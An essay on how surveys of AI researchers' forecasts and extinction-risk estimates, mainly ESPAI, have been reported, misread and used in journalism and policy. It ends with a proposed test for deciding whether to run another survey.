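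To show how much depends on the choice of question, Sundin proposed the headline "50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise!" It uses another question from the 2022 survey, which asked 559 people to divide 100% among possible outcomes of HLMI. On average, they gave 24% to "extremely good" and 26% to "on balance good". Few people would call an "on balance good" outcome paradise, so the parody misuses the survey in the same way as the claim Sundin was mocking. Still, 20% of these respondents gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance, while only 9% gave an extremely bad outcome the same odds, and that result got little attention.

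It is unclear whether the claim changed any decision. It reached a very large audience, so it was a success if readership counts as evidence of value.

### What happened to the 5%

The 2023 results appeared in January 2024, and news sites had trouble describing the median clearly. Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, wrote that "overall" the researchers put the odds at around 5%, which was the median. "Overall" sounds like either an average or a shared view, but the average was 16.2%, and the answers varied too widely to show a shared view.

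Readers can easily mistake a median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction for the claim that 5% of researchers fear extinction. If only 5% of researchers saw any danger and the rest answered zero, the median would be zero.

Errors can also make researchers seem less worried than they were. In a caption about losing control of AI, Gizmodo wrote that "some researchers" gave at least a 10% chance of extinction, but 51% of those who answered that question did. It also reported that roughly half of the optimists gave a very bad outcome a "non-zero" chance, but that figure included only those who gave at least 5%.

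Describing a survey result accurately takes no more words than describing it badly. Scientific American wrote that half of respondents predicted a probability of 5% or more, and TIME (2024), in a profile of Grace, also described what a majority of respondents thought. Organisers can make accurate coverage more likely by putting a sentence that journalists can safely copy at the top of their announcement.

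The people who run a survey can also oversell it. The subtitle of the UCL team's article, "Our survey suggests not", answers the question of whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat of AI. But the survey asked researchers only for their greatest worry.

### Uses in policy research and journalism

These surveys have reached policy discussion, for example, through *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the April 2026 review of forecasting methods. It cites ESPAI, LEAP and the survey by Müller and Bostrom as one kind of evidence among several. According to the review, surveys capture the beliefs of people who know the technology directly, but their wording strongly affects the answers. The review also uses LEAP to show how much experts disagree. When asked how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open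 questions in mathematics, by 2040, a quarter of experts reportedly said 81% and another quarter said 30%. These figures are presumably quartiles, so the answers were more likely "at least 81%" and "at most 30%".

Even this careful review mixes up two surveys. When it describes the 69-year gap in ESPAI, it defines HLMI as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is Müller and Bostrom's definition. ESPAI's definition covers every task and is much more demanding. A policymaker who relied on the review would think the researchers' 2047 date was for a less capable AI than the one they were asked about.

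Some of the best uses of a survey are unplanned. When Palisade Research published its interviews with people from AI companies, SMARTmania set them beside the December 2024 ESPAI results. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and called this absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had put it at about half. Readers could see that Nanda's minimum was the same as the median among 1,489 researchers, while Irving's estimate was far above it. The survey helped readers judge how unusual the two views were, though it couldn't show which was right.

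NDTV's report on fears of AI used surveys more loosely. It said that surveys of researchers and safety experts suggested "growing concern", but the polls and expert ratings it then cited couldn't show growth because they came from different groups answering different questions. In one of them, an AI Policy Institute poll, 83% of Americans favoured regulating or slowing AI development. That figure combines two policies, so a company that wants clear rules and faster progress could quote it as readily as a campaigner for a pause.

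Late publication prevented some uses of the data. In July 2025, AlexChalk asked an online forum for surveys from 2024 or 2025 (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025). AI Impacts had collected such data seven months earlier but did not publish them until fourteen months after the request. AlexChalk wanted surveys "with a similar result" to ESPAI's 5%, perhaps only to learn whether the finding had held up. But if the aim was to find only agreement, AlexChalk could not have learned from a survey that disagreed, and the search has no value under the strict test.

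Many people never heard of the survey results. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), an online panic began in September 2026 after "millions discovered" that leading AI researchers calculate the odds of human extinction. AI Impacts had been publishing researchers' estimates of extremely bad outcomes for years, but the news spread because of researcher Jacob Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic. One of the best arguments for ESPAI is that it corrects the belief that nobody in AI is worried, but it had not done so for these people.

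### A test before the next survey

An organiser who can't point to a decision can still find out whether a survey is likely to be useful. The first step is to list who will use it, by name or at least by job, and ask them what they would do differently after various results. Suppose AI Impacts is planning another round of ESPAI. An official setting a budget for AI safety research might say that a median of 20% would lead to a larger request and that anything between 3% and 15% would change nothing. If every likely user says that no plausible result would change what they do, the survey is probably not worth running for them.

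The organisers and users should then predict the results before anyone answers. This takes an hour or two and prevents people from believing afterwards that they knew the results all along. They might predict a median estimate of extinction risk between 8% and 15%, and a date for high-level machine intelligence between 2032 and 2040. If the results fall inside everyone's ranges, the survey has only confirmed what they believed. That may have some value, but rarely enough to justify spending $100,000.

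It also helps to ask who would be surprised by which results. A forecaster who follows the field would not be surprised that half of researchers see at least a 10% risk, but might be very surprised if the HLMI date had moved later since 2024. Many of the people in the panic that Axios described would be surprised by results that are already public. Another survey would do little for them, and the money might be better spent on telling them about the existing results.

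Someone may already have asked the question. The AI SHARE database covers many polls of the public, and Michael Aird made a spreadsheet of published, planned and proposed surveys about AI safety and governance, partly to avoid duplicated work. At first he shared it only with people at Rethink Priorities and GovAI and a few others, so a newcomer could easily have missed it, though he offered access to anyone who asked. Listing planned surveys is particularly useful because two groups that learn of each other in time can share a sample and send each researcher one invitation instead of two.

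If users want to track change, adding a wave to an existing series is usually better than starting a new survey, because a new questionnaire can't show change until someone repeats it. Another round of ESPAI could be compared with four earlier ones. A single survey is enough when users need the current level of opinion for a one-time decision, as with the legislator's licensing bill.

The organisers should also decide in advance when to stop. Within a wave, this depends on how much precision the users need. With 400 answers, the margin of error for a share near 50% is about five percentage points, and paying each respondent $50 would cost $20,000. AI Impacts recruits thousands of people partly because it shows most questions to only some of them, so a survey with five important questions could be much smaller. It would be best to invite a smaller random group from the start, because closing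 the survey after 400 answers would favour people who reply quickly.

A series needs a stopping rule too, or it may continue out of habit. AI Impacts could, for example, stop after two rounds in which all the main results fell within their predicted ranges and no named user could describe a choice the results had affected. But stopping completely would leave no recent baseline when the next shock comes. A cheaper compromise would be to keep asking a few hundred researchers a handful of core questions, and return to the full survey when the answers to one of them shift more than anyone predicted.
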